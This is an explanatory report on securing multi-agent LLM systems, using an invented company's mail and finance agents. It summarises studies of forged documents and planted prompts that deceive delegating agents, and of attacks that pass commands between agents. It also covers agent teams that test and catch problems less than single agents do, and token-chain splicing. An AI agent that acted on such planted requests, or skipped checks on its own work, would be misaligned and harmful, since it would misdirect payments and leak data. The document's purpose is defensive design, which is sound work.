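Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, made a similar comparison with newer models in two widely used products, Claude Code and Codex. The agents answered 180 questions about fictional events from a folder of files that contained both the true record and forged ones. Each forgery had a date that was too early and no reference number, faults that a careful reader could spot. The strong models were Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the weaker ones were Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra.

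| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weak model reads the files | Strong model relies on a weak one | Strong model relies on an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Each number is a count of wrong answers out of 180. Delegation did little harm when the helper was as strong as the lead agent, so the main cause of the harm was the weaker reader. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference number in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing number in only 96 runs. Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96, so Haiku's omissions cannot fully explain the errors. Opus 5 also took about half as many steps when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that it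 had fewer occasions to check, but they did not test this.

Using a strong model to read the files doesn't guarantee that it will detect a forgery either. When GPT-5.6-sol read the files itself, it accepted a simpler forgery, a notice that claimed to correct the true record, in 172 of 180 cases.

Explicit instructions to the agents failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The successful attacks were false statements of fact, like Ana's sentence about Supplier 114. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes a similar case in which a payment agent makes an unauthorised transaction because it trusts another agent's false analysis. Wang and Mannby tested only answers to questions, and a model might be more careful before changing a bank account.

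Access to the original evidence greatly reduced errors. In a simulated chain, five strong models repeated a deceived agent's error in 751 of 757 cases, but made no errors in 780 cases when they also received the source. In a test with real files, requiring the helper to quote the original record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. A verifier told only that the files might be unreliable did about as well, with 1 error in 40.

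The mail agent could likewise attach the supposed supplier's email to its request. The finance agent would then have evidence that a stranger had asked for the change, but its model would also be exposed to everything the stranger wrote. In these experiments the source contained the truth, but here the email is forged, so reading it in full would not reveal whether the supplier had really changed banks. To find out, someone would have to ask the supplier through contact details the company already had.

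### How often requests between agents get through

Published success rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested 18 models in July 2025. Seventeen ran a malicious program when a user's prompt asked them to, 15 did so because of a planted document, and all 18 did so when another agent passed on the command. But the researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it failed once in up to 18 attempts, and the receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. The result shows that none of the models was immune, but not how often each would fail.

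Some smaller tests found more resistance. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), two planted prompts each failed in all five trials against a lead agent and its helpers connected through A2A. One of the prompts succeeded in three of five trials when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. Five trials are far too few for a reliable rate, but the change fits the earlier point that an attacker can keep sending emails.

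In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a student's agent asked an acquaintance's agent to invite someone to a gathering without revealing who was behind it. The acquaintance's agent hid the student's role in one configuration and revealed it in another. Agents often refused to take part or failed to send the invitation. They were much less careful with requests that looked harmless. When several students' agents each asked about a professor's availability on a different day, the professor's agent disclosed its calendar in every run.

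Planted text can also become less effective as agents reword it. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, found one route where each handover succeeded 74 per cent of the time and the average chain lasted three handovers. The supplier's text needs only one handover between agents, so the invented company could not rely on rewording to stop it.

The results for 2026 models are fairly consistent. Blunt instructions in a file or document now fail most of the time against the stronger models. Similar content is much more dangerous once a handover has turned it into a user's request, or a weaker agent has summarised it without its warning signs. None of the experiments tested how often a finance agent would change a real supplier's bank details, and models released since then might respond differently. The result from He and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that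 better models alone would solve the problem, because the helper had no way to detect that its instructions came from a file.

### Agents in teams check less

Agents can also miss problems when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept costs low, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

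Programs built by teams usually caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

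To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem after discovering it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Each agent tended to keep to its own part of the job. For the recommender, the same differences consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

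Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought sepsis results back to the single agent's level for every model, but only partly closed the recommender gap for Opus 4.6. The study covered only Claude models and had no attacker, so it does not show that an agent responsible for safety would stop a forged request.

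The mail agent and the finance agent could easily divide their work in the same way. The mail agent's job is to pass on what suppliers want, and the finance agent's job is to keep the accounts up to date, so neither is clearly responsible for checking whether a supplier has really changed banks. The company should assign that responsibility, but copying the experiment's safety lead, which could change any file in the project, would be risky. An equivalent agent at the invented company would need to read the mail and control the accounts, and the company created separate agents so that no single agent could do both. Ben could do this check instead, with software that holds every change of bank details until he has confirmed it with the supplier.

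## Limiting and recording authority at each handover

Ben has time to confirm a change of bank details, but he can't confirm every request that one agent sends another. The company can make most of those requests harmless without involving him by limiting the authority each one carries. At present, the finance agent uses the same credential, with all three of its rights, whether it looks up an invoice or changes an account number. The accounts system's log shows only the finance agent in both cases.

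The standards for limiting authority mostly assume that a person starts the task. So suppose the company lets Ana ask the mail agent about invoices, which she can't do now. She asks whether the company has paid a certain invoice, the mail agent passes the question to the finance agent, and the finance agent reads the ledger.

### Three ways to pass authority along

In the crudest method, an administrator issues a single token that covers everything the agents might need, and each agent passes it unchanged to the next. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) treats this as common practice among agent developers. For the invented company it would be a step backwards, because the mail agent would hold a token that can release payments.

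With *impersonation*, the agents use a token in Ana's name. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines an impersonating program as one that the receiving system cannot tell apart from the user. The agents can't exceed Ana's rights, but unless someone limits the token, they get all of them, including rights in systems unrelated to invoices. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf*, a post about a demonstration system, adds that if the agent calls others, the whole chain appears in the log under one identity.

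With *delegation*, the token identifies both Ana and the agent acting for her. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that any service dealing with an agent should be able to verify which person it acts for and exactly what that person has authorised.

| Method | What the finance agent could do for Ana | Who appears in the accounts system's log |
|---|---|---|
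| One broad token | Use all three of its rights | The token's account |
| Impersonation | Read the ledger; use Ana's rights in any other system the token covers | Ana |
| Delegation | Read the ledger, if the company limits the token to what both may do | Ana and the finance agent, with the mail agent as an earlier step |

### What token exchange records

Under the standard, a program that receives a token can trade it for another that suits the next system in the chain. For Ana's question, the exchange would go like this:

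1. The mail agent's software obtains a token for calling the finance agent. The token names Ana as the subject and the mail agent as the actor.
2. The mail agent sends the question to the finance agent, and its software attaches the token.
3. The finance agent's software sends that token to the company's authorisation server, together with a token that proves its own identity. It asks for a new token that works only at the accounts system and only for reading the ledger.
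4. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues the new token.
5. The finance agent's software presents the new token to the accounts system, which returns the ledger entry.

Without its signature, issuer and expiry time, the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "aud": "accounts-system",
  "scope": "ledger:read",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": {
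      "sub": "mail-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" is the person the agents are working for. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the "act" inside it identifies the previous one. Developers can easily get this order wrong. The sample tokens in Red Hat's post put the agent in the top-level "sub" and the user inside "act", so a system that follows the standard would treat the user as acting for the agent.

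The token lists the earlier actors, but Jones and colleagues call them "informational only" and forbid the receiving system to use them in deciding on access. The accounts system therefore could not refuse a request on the grounds that it had passed through an agent that reads outside mail. The authorisation server could apply such a rule before it issues the token, but the standard leaves that policy to the company. The standard also doesn't require the new token to grant less authority than the old one. An optional field, "may_act", can list who may act for the subject, but servers do not have to use it.

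Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the token records the actors but not the limits that applied at each handover. It also doesn't record who wrote the text behind a request. If a supplier's email had altered Ana's question on the way, the token would be the same.

The recorded chain of delegation may also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, describes how a compromised agent could present the server with the user token from one task and the agent token from another. Because both tokens are genuine, the server could sign a record of a delegation that never happened. The write-up reports no test against a real server, but the standard does lack a rule that the two tokens must come from the same task.

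Two proposals would fill some of these gaps. Liu and colleagues want the server to add a signed record at every handover that includes the limits it applied, and to reject any handover that widens them. The delegating agent could also sign the record. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so the records from five handovers, the recommended maximum, could fill more than half of the 8 kilobytes that many web proxies accept for a request's headers. The proposal also covers only straight chains, not ones that branch and rejoin.

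*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preserving the chain and controlling how much of it each recipient sees. For example, a bank's payment system might need only the name of the last actor. Both documents are drafts of a kind that anyone may submit to the IETF, and Liu and colleagues' draft expires on 8 December 2026.

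### Intersecting the grants

*Attenuation* is the rule that each handover may narrow the authority passed on but never widen it. One way to guarantee this is to apply the rule behind GitLab's composite identity to the whole chain, so that each task gets only the rights that all its participants share. If G₀ is the grant of the person who starts the task, and G₁ to Gₙ are the grants of the agents it passes through, the authority at the end is

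G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so the result contains only the rights that appear in every grant. Another agent in the chain can remove rights but not add any. For Ana and the finance agent, the calculation is

{read the ledger} ∩ {read the ledger, change bank details, release payments} = {read the ledger}

If a planted sentence led the finance agent to try to change a bank account during Ana's task, the accounts system would reject the change, because the token permits only reading.

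The same calculation for Ben leaves no rights. He may approve changes and payments, the finance agent may make them, and no right appears in both grants. The company probably wants this, because it stops Ben from using the finance agent to start a payment that he later approves. If he needs the agent to look things up for him, an administrator has to give him the right to read the ledger.

The mail agent is harder to handle because it has no rights in the accounts system, so including it in the calculation would leave Ana with none either. Red Hat's system includes every agent but avoids this problem by giving each one a list of capabilities separate from its credentials. The invented company could list "ask for an invoice's payment status on someone's behalf" for the mail agent. Ana's question would then go through with authority to learn the payment status but nothing else in the ledger.

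In Red Hat's demonstration, a user with access to finance and administration documents could open three of five test documents directly, but only two through an agent for finance and engineering. A separate policy program computes the intersection of the user's and agent's permissions, so a deceived model can't change the result. The program also includes earlier actors in the chain in this calculation, which departs from the token exchange standard.

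The intersection works only where a token accompanies the request. When Ana plants her sentence about Supplier 114 in a report, the report agent saves a file without a token. The finance agent reads the file a week later under whatever grant it has at the time.

An agent can also bypass the calculation by reusing what is in its memory. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the example of an agent that serves two colleagues, only one of whom may see revenue figures. If the agent prepares an answer with those figures for the permitted colleague and later reuses it for the other, it makes no new request, so no system checks a token. Silverlock suggests labelling every item in the agent's context with the authority used to obtain it, but concedes that nobody can yet build this from end to end. Until then, a company can run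 the agent separately for each person, or restrict it to information that all its users may see.

### Jobs that no person started

Most of the invented company's work starts without a request from Ana or anyone else. The mail agent processes the mailbox at night, and the finance agent reads the shared folder on a schedule. Red Hat's policy program rejects any request that isn't made on behalf of a user, so it would block both jobs.

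*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a draft that a later version has replaced, took the opposite approach and let an agent working on its own omit the field for the person who started the task. The intersection then includes only the agents' grants, so a scheduled job that the finance agent runs alone would have all three of that agent's rights.

Treating the job as a principal with its own grant is safer. In Silverlock's proposal, a person defines a template for each type of task, and every run gets a new credential from it. The credential covers only what the template, the agent and whoever or whatever started the run all permit. Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers, using a grant that lasts ten minutes.

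For the invented company, the template for the mailbox job might permit looking up the payment status of invoices, and the template for the folder job might permit reading the ledger. Neither would permit changing bank details. Requests arising from the supplier's forged email and Ana's planted sentence would then be refused, even if every model in the chain treated them as genuine. However, the company could no longer make genuine changes to those details automatically, because each change would need its own grant.

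The token's subject should be the job rather than Ben, even if he approved the template. Otherwise the log would attribute the job's 3 a.m. read of the ledger to Ben.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every handover. With a *capability token*, the holder can add a limit and pass the token on without asking anyone. The 2014 paper *Macaroons* introduced one design, based on message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short code that a program computes from a text and a secret key, and nobody can work out the key from the code.

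The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key K and computes the first code, s₀. Each holder who adds a limit uses the previous code as the key for the next:

s₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = MAC(s₀, "payment status only")

s₂ = MAC(s₁, "invoice 2231 only")

The holder passes on the identifier, both limits and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The agent that receives them can add further limits but can't remove any. When the token comes back, the service recomputes the codes from K and checks that the last one matches the code in the token. To remove the second limit, the agent would have to supply s₁, which it never received and can't calculate from s₂.

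The mail agent could attach such a token to its question, and the finance agent could present it to the accounts system instead of its own credential. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler, because the authority arrives with the request. It helps only if the finance agent's software stops using the agent's own credential for requests from the mail agent. The token must also be narrow when the service issues it, since a deceived mail agent has no reason to add limits and could pass on everything it holds.

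Biscuit, a newer format that the Eclipse Foundation hosts, replaces the shared secret with signatures that anyone can check using public information instead of the issuer's key. According to Biscuit's library documentation, a holder can narrow a token's permissions "without communicating with anyone". That is convenient when agents run in different places, but the issuer has no record of the handover until somebody uses the token.

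Narrowing a token does not protect it against theft. Most access tokens work for any program that has a copy. A standard called DPoP instead binds the token to its holder. The holder's software uses a private key to sign a new proof for each request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token. In Silverlock's design, the software around the model keeps the key, and the model never receives it.

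The proof covers the address of the request and the type of operation, such as reading or writing, but not the contents. If the finance agent's software sends a new account number for Supplier 114, the proof shows that this software wrote to the supplier's record but not which number it sent. Silverlock therefore calls for the software to finalize the complete request, including the account number, before checking it, and then send exactly that request. A bound token, like a signed message, gives no protection once an email has deceived the rightful holder.

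### What the common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how far four popular ways of building and connecting agents apply such limits by default. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, read the relevant code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. For each, they considered four situations: an outsider misuses an agent's legitimate authority, steals a token, gets an agent to exceed its task, or takes over a sub-agent that has too much authority.

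LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in protection against any of these. MCP's authorisation rules partly protected against stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server, but they did not narrow authority from one agent to the next. These results apply to default settings, and developers can add the missing checks. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

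MCP's rules help only where developers follow them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40 per cent offered their tools without authentication.

They also built a *broker*, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, it issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call against that token. They simulated 2,000 handovers in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time with a broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

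These figures come almost entirely from the design of the test. The broad token covered everything, so a hijacked agent was bound to reach everything, and 1.5 is the average number of actions in the tasks that the simulation assigned. A company whose tasks need 200 actions each would get a figure of 200. The more useful finding is that this number depends on the size of the task, so it stays the same when the company adds systems.

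The simulation did not include a language model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker, so others can't repeat the test. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In one further test, a stolen token worked because the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Each check takes about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay is not a reason to do without a broker.

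### Adding purpose and destination to the grant

A right such as "send email" can be too broad even for a single task. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) makes each grant more specific by stating who holds it, its purpose, the types of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further handovers it allows. An agent can pass on a grant only if every part stays the same or gets narrower, and the number of remaining handovers must fall each time. A program outside the models checks each action against the grant.

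The researchers tested DelegateGuard with 45 attacks on five office tasks, such as sorting email and summarising a contract. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. The researchers point out that any correct implementation would do so, because each attack required something outside the grant. The models are far weaker than those a company would use in late 2026, but that matters less because the checks don't depend on the model.

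In a more realistic test, agents running Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could try again after a refusal. Without DelegateGuard, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84 per cent). With it, data leaked in nine (20 per cent), and the agents completed all 45 of the runs that had no attack. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read. The grant permitted the comments, and DelegateGuard did not examine their contents.

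Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores content has this gap. If a grant permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, the check must also allow a message containing a secret, because it receives the same information in both cases. In a simulation of complete tasks, a filter that inspected content and blocked every message containing the secret stopped all leaks, but agents completed only 20 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

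As with the code comments, a grant can ensure that the mail agent replies only to the supplier who asked, but it can't limit what the reply contains. The short program that passes the mail agent only "paid" or "unpaid" would leave it with much less information to disclose.

The grant itself also has to be right. When the researchers added one convenient outside destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the checking program was unchanged. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary operation, blocked legitimate work. Staff would notice those within a day, but an extra destination may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

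### Checking what a task has already touched

In the proposal from Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that the permitted actions should depend on what data has already been read during the task, whereas a fixed grant permits the same actions throughout. The system checks each action against the agent's identity, what its task permits and which protected data has been accessed during the task. Reading protected data removes some of the remaining rights, and no one can restore them during that task.

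In the nightly job, the agent starts with access to the payment processor, two ledgers, a support desk and the finance team's chat channel. When the processor's report arrives, the software withholds it from the model and closes the connections to the processor and the support desk. It releases the report once every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If any confirmation is missing, the report stays withheld. One of the ledgers contains a planted note asking the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the software blocks the attempt because the support desk connection is closed. The agent can still post its summary to the finance channel, in a fixed format with no free text.

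Silverlock designed this mainly to stop leaks, but the invented company could also use it to remove a task's right to change bank details once the task contains text from outside. The proposal already has a similar rule that gives a task reduced rights from the beginning if it starts with material of unknown origin. That rule would cover a task that starts with a request from the mail agent.

Silverlock offers a design with a worked example but reports no trial. The proposal also suits Cloudflare's business, since the company sells network services that could enforce such rules. Silverlock acknowledges that broad rules will also block harmless work. For instance, the mail agent has to email a supplier after learning an invoice's status, so a rule that closed all outside routes after any reading of the ledger would make the agent useless.

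### Keeping the chain in the log

A log that shows only the last account in the chain is of little use after an incident. In the ADK repository, for example, it would have shown a trusted collaborator issuing a command. Silverlock proposes recording the task and its template, who started it, the current agent, the operation, the data or system affected, and the decision. The enforcement points should generate these entries, because whatever misled the model could also distort its own report.

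If the company had limited the mailbox job to payment status, the entry for the forged email might look like this:

```
task:         mailbox job, 4 December, 02:13
template:     invoice enquiries, approved by Ben
chain:        mailbox job -> mail agent -> finance agent
operation:    change bank details, supplier 114
permitted:    read payment status
source text:  email 88213, outside sender
decision:     refused
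```

The line for the source text is an addition to Silverlock's list. Without it, an investigator could see that the mailbox job requested the change but not which of the night's emails caused it. DelegateGuard similarly records whether a tool's output, shared memory or another agent's message influenced each action.

The authorisation server should keep its own record of every handover, as the write-up on false chains recommends, so that an investigator can compare that record with the chain in a token. These logs also collect a lot of information about employees and suppliers. Silverlock advises against storing whole prompts and replies by default, and an email's reference number is usually enough to find the original.

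### Withdrawing authority from running agents

Suppose Ben discovers the forged email while the agents are still working and cancels the mailbox job. Under the token exchange standard, this may not stop the finance agent. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old token leaves the new one valid unless the company has built a way to connect them.

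Short token lifetimes limit the damage. Liu and colleagues recommend 5 to 15 minutes, but lifetimes can add up. If each token lasts ten minutes and an agent exchanges the first just before it expires, a cancelled task can continue for almost 20 minutes after the first token was issued. The server can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from. It should also withhold refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens after the original has expired.

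DelegateGuard links each grant of authority to the one above it. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant below it, and DelegateGuard checks the whole chain of grants before each action. This matters for sub-agents that wait in a queue and start work after someone has cancelled the task. Tran-Truong and colleagues simulated five such cases. A simple list of permitted destinations allowed all five actions because the destinations were still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused all five.

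Checking every link is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each check may require a call to another company's server. In that case, Liu and colleagues would accept authority that expires quickly, combined with notices when it is cancelled.

A sub-agent can keep running after it loses its authority. It may retry refused calls, use up computing time or send data it has already read over a connection that is still open. Silverlock's design therefore also stops outstanding work and closes connections when a task loses rights. These steps don't reverse completed actions, so if the finance agent has already released a payment, Ben has to call the bank.

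### A permitted payment to the wrong account

Suppose the company does all of this. It gives the finance agent a grant to pay one invoice of 8,000 euros to Supplier 114 within ten minutes, binds the token to the agent's software, and records the full chain in the log. But a week earlier, an employee copied a new account number for Supplier 114 from a forged email into the accounts system.

The payment passes every check because the agent, the supplier, the amount and the time are all within the grant. Adding the account number to the grant would help only if the number came from a reliable source. If it came from the forged email, the software would restrict the payment to the wrong account. A check based only on who is acting, and under what grant, gives the same result for the real account and the false one, so someone has to find out whose account it is. This limitation is why Tran-Truong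 and colleagues' proof applies here, and why Prasad and colleagues place the safety of a request's contents outside the scope of their proposal.

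## Choosing which actions and outputs need a person's approval

Ben can phone the supplier to find out whose account number an email contains. The company still has to decide which other tool calls should wait for his approval, and where in the chain its software should hold them. A *gate* is an enforcement point that holds a tool call until a check succeeds. The check can be Ben's decision, or a new, narrower grant that software issues under conditions he set beforehand.

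### Cutting every path to an action

The path search found eight cases of indirect access in the example company. Three start with suppliers, two with Ana and three with Ben. A set of gates protects a right only if every path to that right passes through at least one gate. In graph theory, a set of edges with this property is called a *cut*, because removing the edges separates the starting points from the target.

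Ana's and Ben's paths run through the shared folder, so an approval gate on the mail agent's call to the finance agent would not cover them, even though that call carries text from strangers.

| Gates on | Paths closed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The mail agent's call to the finance agent | 3 of 8 | Everything Ana and Ben can cause through the shared folder |
| That call, and the finance agent's reading of the shared folder | 8 of 8 | Nothing, but someone has to decide on every invoice query and every report |
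| Changing bank details and releasing payments | 6 of 8 | Suppliers and Ben can still cause the finance agent to read the ledger |
| The same two actions, and ledger data leaving by email | 6 of 8 | The same reading, but the data can't reach suppliers without a check |

The company needs the third gate because it can't sensibly hold every reading of the ledger for approval. The mail agent needs a reading each time a supplier asks about an invoice, and harm comes only if other data leaves with the answer. It is better for software to hold the finance agent's reply than the mail agent's email, because once the mail agent's model has reworded the reply, software can't easily tell which figures came from the ledger. Answers of "paid" or "unpaid" from the short invoice-status program can pass without approval, and any other reply waits for a person to approve it.

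It makes more sense to choose gates by how few legitimate requests they would hold than by how few gates there are. A single gate between the finance agent and its account would close all eight paths, but it would also hold every invoice query. Suppose that on an ordinary day the mail agent sends 200 invoice queries, and the finance agent reads 6 reports, releases 20 payments and changes one supplier's bank details. Gates on the call and the folder would hold 206 requests, while gates on the two actions would hold 21. At five minutes per request, Ben would spend about 17 hours on the first set and an hour and three quarters on the second. For a large diagram, the company can weight each edge by its daily count and use a standard minimum-cut algorithm to find the set with the lowest total.

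A gate is weaker than a missing edge, because it opens whenever Ben approves, even if he has believed a false request.

### Near the resource or near the source

The same gate can sit in several places in the software. Surapani and colleagues compare six, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that carries out the action. The closer a gate is to the model, the more information about the task it can use, but the easier it is to bypass. A guard beside the model fails if the agent can reach the tool by another route. A check inside the service is hard to bypass, but it often has only the name of the account that made the request.

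For changes to bank details, an approval gate is stronger in the accounts system than in the finance agent's own software. A gate in the accounts system would stop unapproved changes by the finance agent, a thief with a copy of its token, or the employee who typed in a number from a forged email. It would also cover routes the company left off its diagram. A gate in the agent's software would miss the thief and the employee. But on its own, the accounts system can show Ben only that the finance agent has asked to change the account number for Supplier 114, which isn't enough to decide on. The finance agent's software therefore has to send the delegation chain and the source email's reference number with the request.

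Companies that rely on their cloud provider's permission system get the strong boundary but not this context. Surapani and colleagues examined the agent permission systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These systems can limit the kinds of tool or service an agent may use, but they don't record which task justifies a call or take into account what the agent has already read.

A second gate near the source can still save work. The mail agent's software could block all requests except invoice queries and changes of bank details before they reach the finance agent or Ben. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a risk of multi-agent systems, so a simple filter is useful even if an attacker could get around it.

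### Sorting the actions

Surapani and colleagues suggest three levels of control. Low-risk reads need only a narrow token and a log entry, medium-risk operations need a check at the server, and high-risk actions need fresh approval from whoever delegated the authority. They count external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments as high-risk. If the company applied this literally, Ben would have to approve every email that the mail agent writes to a supplier. The company needs finer distinctions, and six tests provide most of them.

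*Reversibility* depends on what can happen before anyone notices. Ben can restore an old account number in a minute, but he can't recover the payments that went to the new one. *Value* covers data as well as money. An *effect on outsiders* matters because the company can't correct a supplier's copy of an email or make the supplier forget it.

*Granting access or creating an agent* may do no damage at the time, but it changes the diagram. If an administrator's agent gives a new program its own credential for the accounts system, that program may be able to bypass a gate in the finance agent's software. A *change of identity* matters when the new identity has rights that the requester lacks and the action uses them.

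The last test is whether an input that determines the damage, such as an account number, came from *untrusted content* and hasn't been confirmed against a record the company already trusts. A test for any influence from untrusted content would cover almost everything the company does, because every invoice comes from outside.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes an attack that shows why the inputs matter. The researchers tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. The owner of a smart home asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message. The agent followed the correct plan, reading the message and then granting access, but it granted access to the attacker.

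| Action | What decides | Trusted records confirm the inputs | Outside text alone supplied an important input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email in the invoice mailbox | Changes nothing | Allow | Allow |
| Look up whether an invoice has been paid | Reads one fact from the ledger | Log | Log |
| Read a supplier's whole payment history | Value of the data | Log | Step up |
| Release a payment of up to 10,000 euros | Hard to reverse | Step up | Approve |
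| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects every later payment | Approve | Approve, after checking with the supplier |
| Email other ledger data outside the company | Affects outsiders and is irreversible | Approve | Refuse |
| Add a caller to the finance agent, share its connection or create an agent | Grants access | Approve | Refuse |
| Use Ben's login, or approve a payment | Change of identity | Refuse | Refuse |

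"Log" means the action goes ahead but leaves a full entry for someone to review later. When a payment needs a step-up, the authorisation server could issue the new grant automatically if the amount matches an order and the account number matches the supplier's record. Ben would then decide only on the mismatches, which would be far fewer than 21 requests a day.

When an action meets several tests, the strictest result should apply. If a company instead added up points for each test, a low value might offset a serious danger, and a 40-euro payment to a stranger's account might go through without approval. Surapani and colleagues similarly would use risk scores to require extra approval or logging, but never to override an absolute prohibition.

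### Outputs

A gate on tool calls can miss the finance agent's reply to the mail agent. The finance agent was allowed to make the tool call that read the ledger, and its reply is text the model writes afterwards. An email needs checks on both tool calls and outputs, because sending it is a tool call and its body is an output.

Where possible, the company should give an output a fixed form instead of sending it to a person for approval. Surapani and colleagues recommend limiting how much of a tool's result returns to the model and removing sensitive fields first. The finance agent can't disclose a bank account number that its model never received. Free text that contains ledger data can wait for approval, and there should be little of it once routine questions get answers in a fixed form.

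The company also needs a rule for conclusions that an agent draws from several permitted sources, such as a summary of which suppliers the company pays late. Surapani and colleagues mention human approval for high-risk outputs of this kind, though they consider the whole problem unsettled. The example company can reasonably base its rule on where the output is going. The summary can go to Ben without approval, but not to the mail agent.

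An output can also cause harm inside the company when another agent or a person acts on it. The report agent needs no special right to save a report containing Ana's sentence about Supplier 114. Asking Ben to read every report would be a poor solution because most reports change nothing. If the finance agent later tries to act on the sentence, the gate on bank details catches the attempt. But if the finance agent instead tells Ben that "the supplier has confirmed the new account", there is no tool call for the gate to catch, and Ben may make the change himself. Statements like this need a link to the evidence, and Ben should treat them as unconfirmed without one.

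### Limits on totals

A limit on each payment does not limit how much an agent can spend in total. The finance agent could make fifty payments of 10,000 euros, each within its limit, and move 500,000 euros. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may not be valid as the fiftieth. They name limits on totals as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

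For money, the calculation is easy. Let S be the sum of all payments released in the past 24 hours and all those awaiting release, a the new payment and L the limit. The software lets the payment through only if

S + a ≤ L

With a limit of 50,000 euros, five payments of 10,000 pass and the sixth waits for approval. The sum must include payments awaiting release. Otherwise the finance agent could submit all fifty at once, and each would pass because nothing had gone out yet. The software must also check each payment and add it to the sum in a single step, so that two requests can't both use the last 10,000 euros.

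The scope of the limit matters just as much. If each supplier has a separate limit of 50,000 euros, ten suppliers bring the total back to 500,000. A limit for each task or agent has the same weakness, since an attacker can trigger several tasks. The accounts system should therefore keep one total for everything that agents release, with smaller limits inside it if the company wants them. That total should always cover the previous 24 hours. If it reset at midnight, 50,000 euros could go out at 11.59 p.m. and another 50,000 two minutes later.

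With a daily limit on total payments, the possible loss grows each day until someone reviews them. If Ben reviews the payments once a week, a daily limit of 50,000 euros still allows a loss of about 350,000 euros. Legitimate payments may also exceed the limit at the end of the month, so a payment that would exceed it should wait for a person's decision instead of failing.

Information is harder to add up than money. The company can limit the mail agent to, say, 300 invoice queries a day, or to one supplier's invoices per task. But there is no agreed unit for measuring how much the agent learns from the answers, and ten well-chosen queries may reveal more than 300 random ones.

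### Rules that depend on the path

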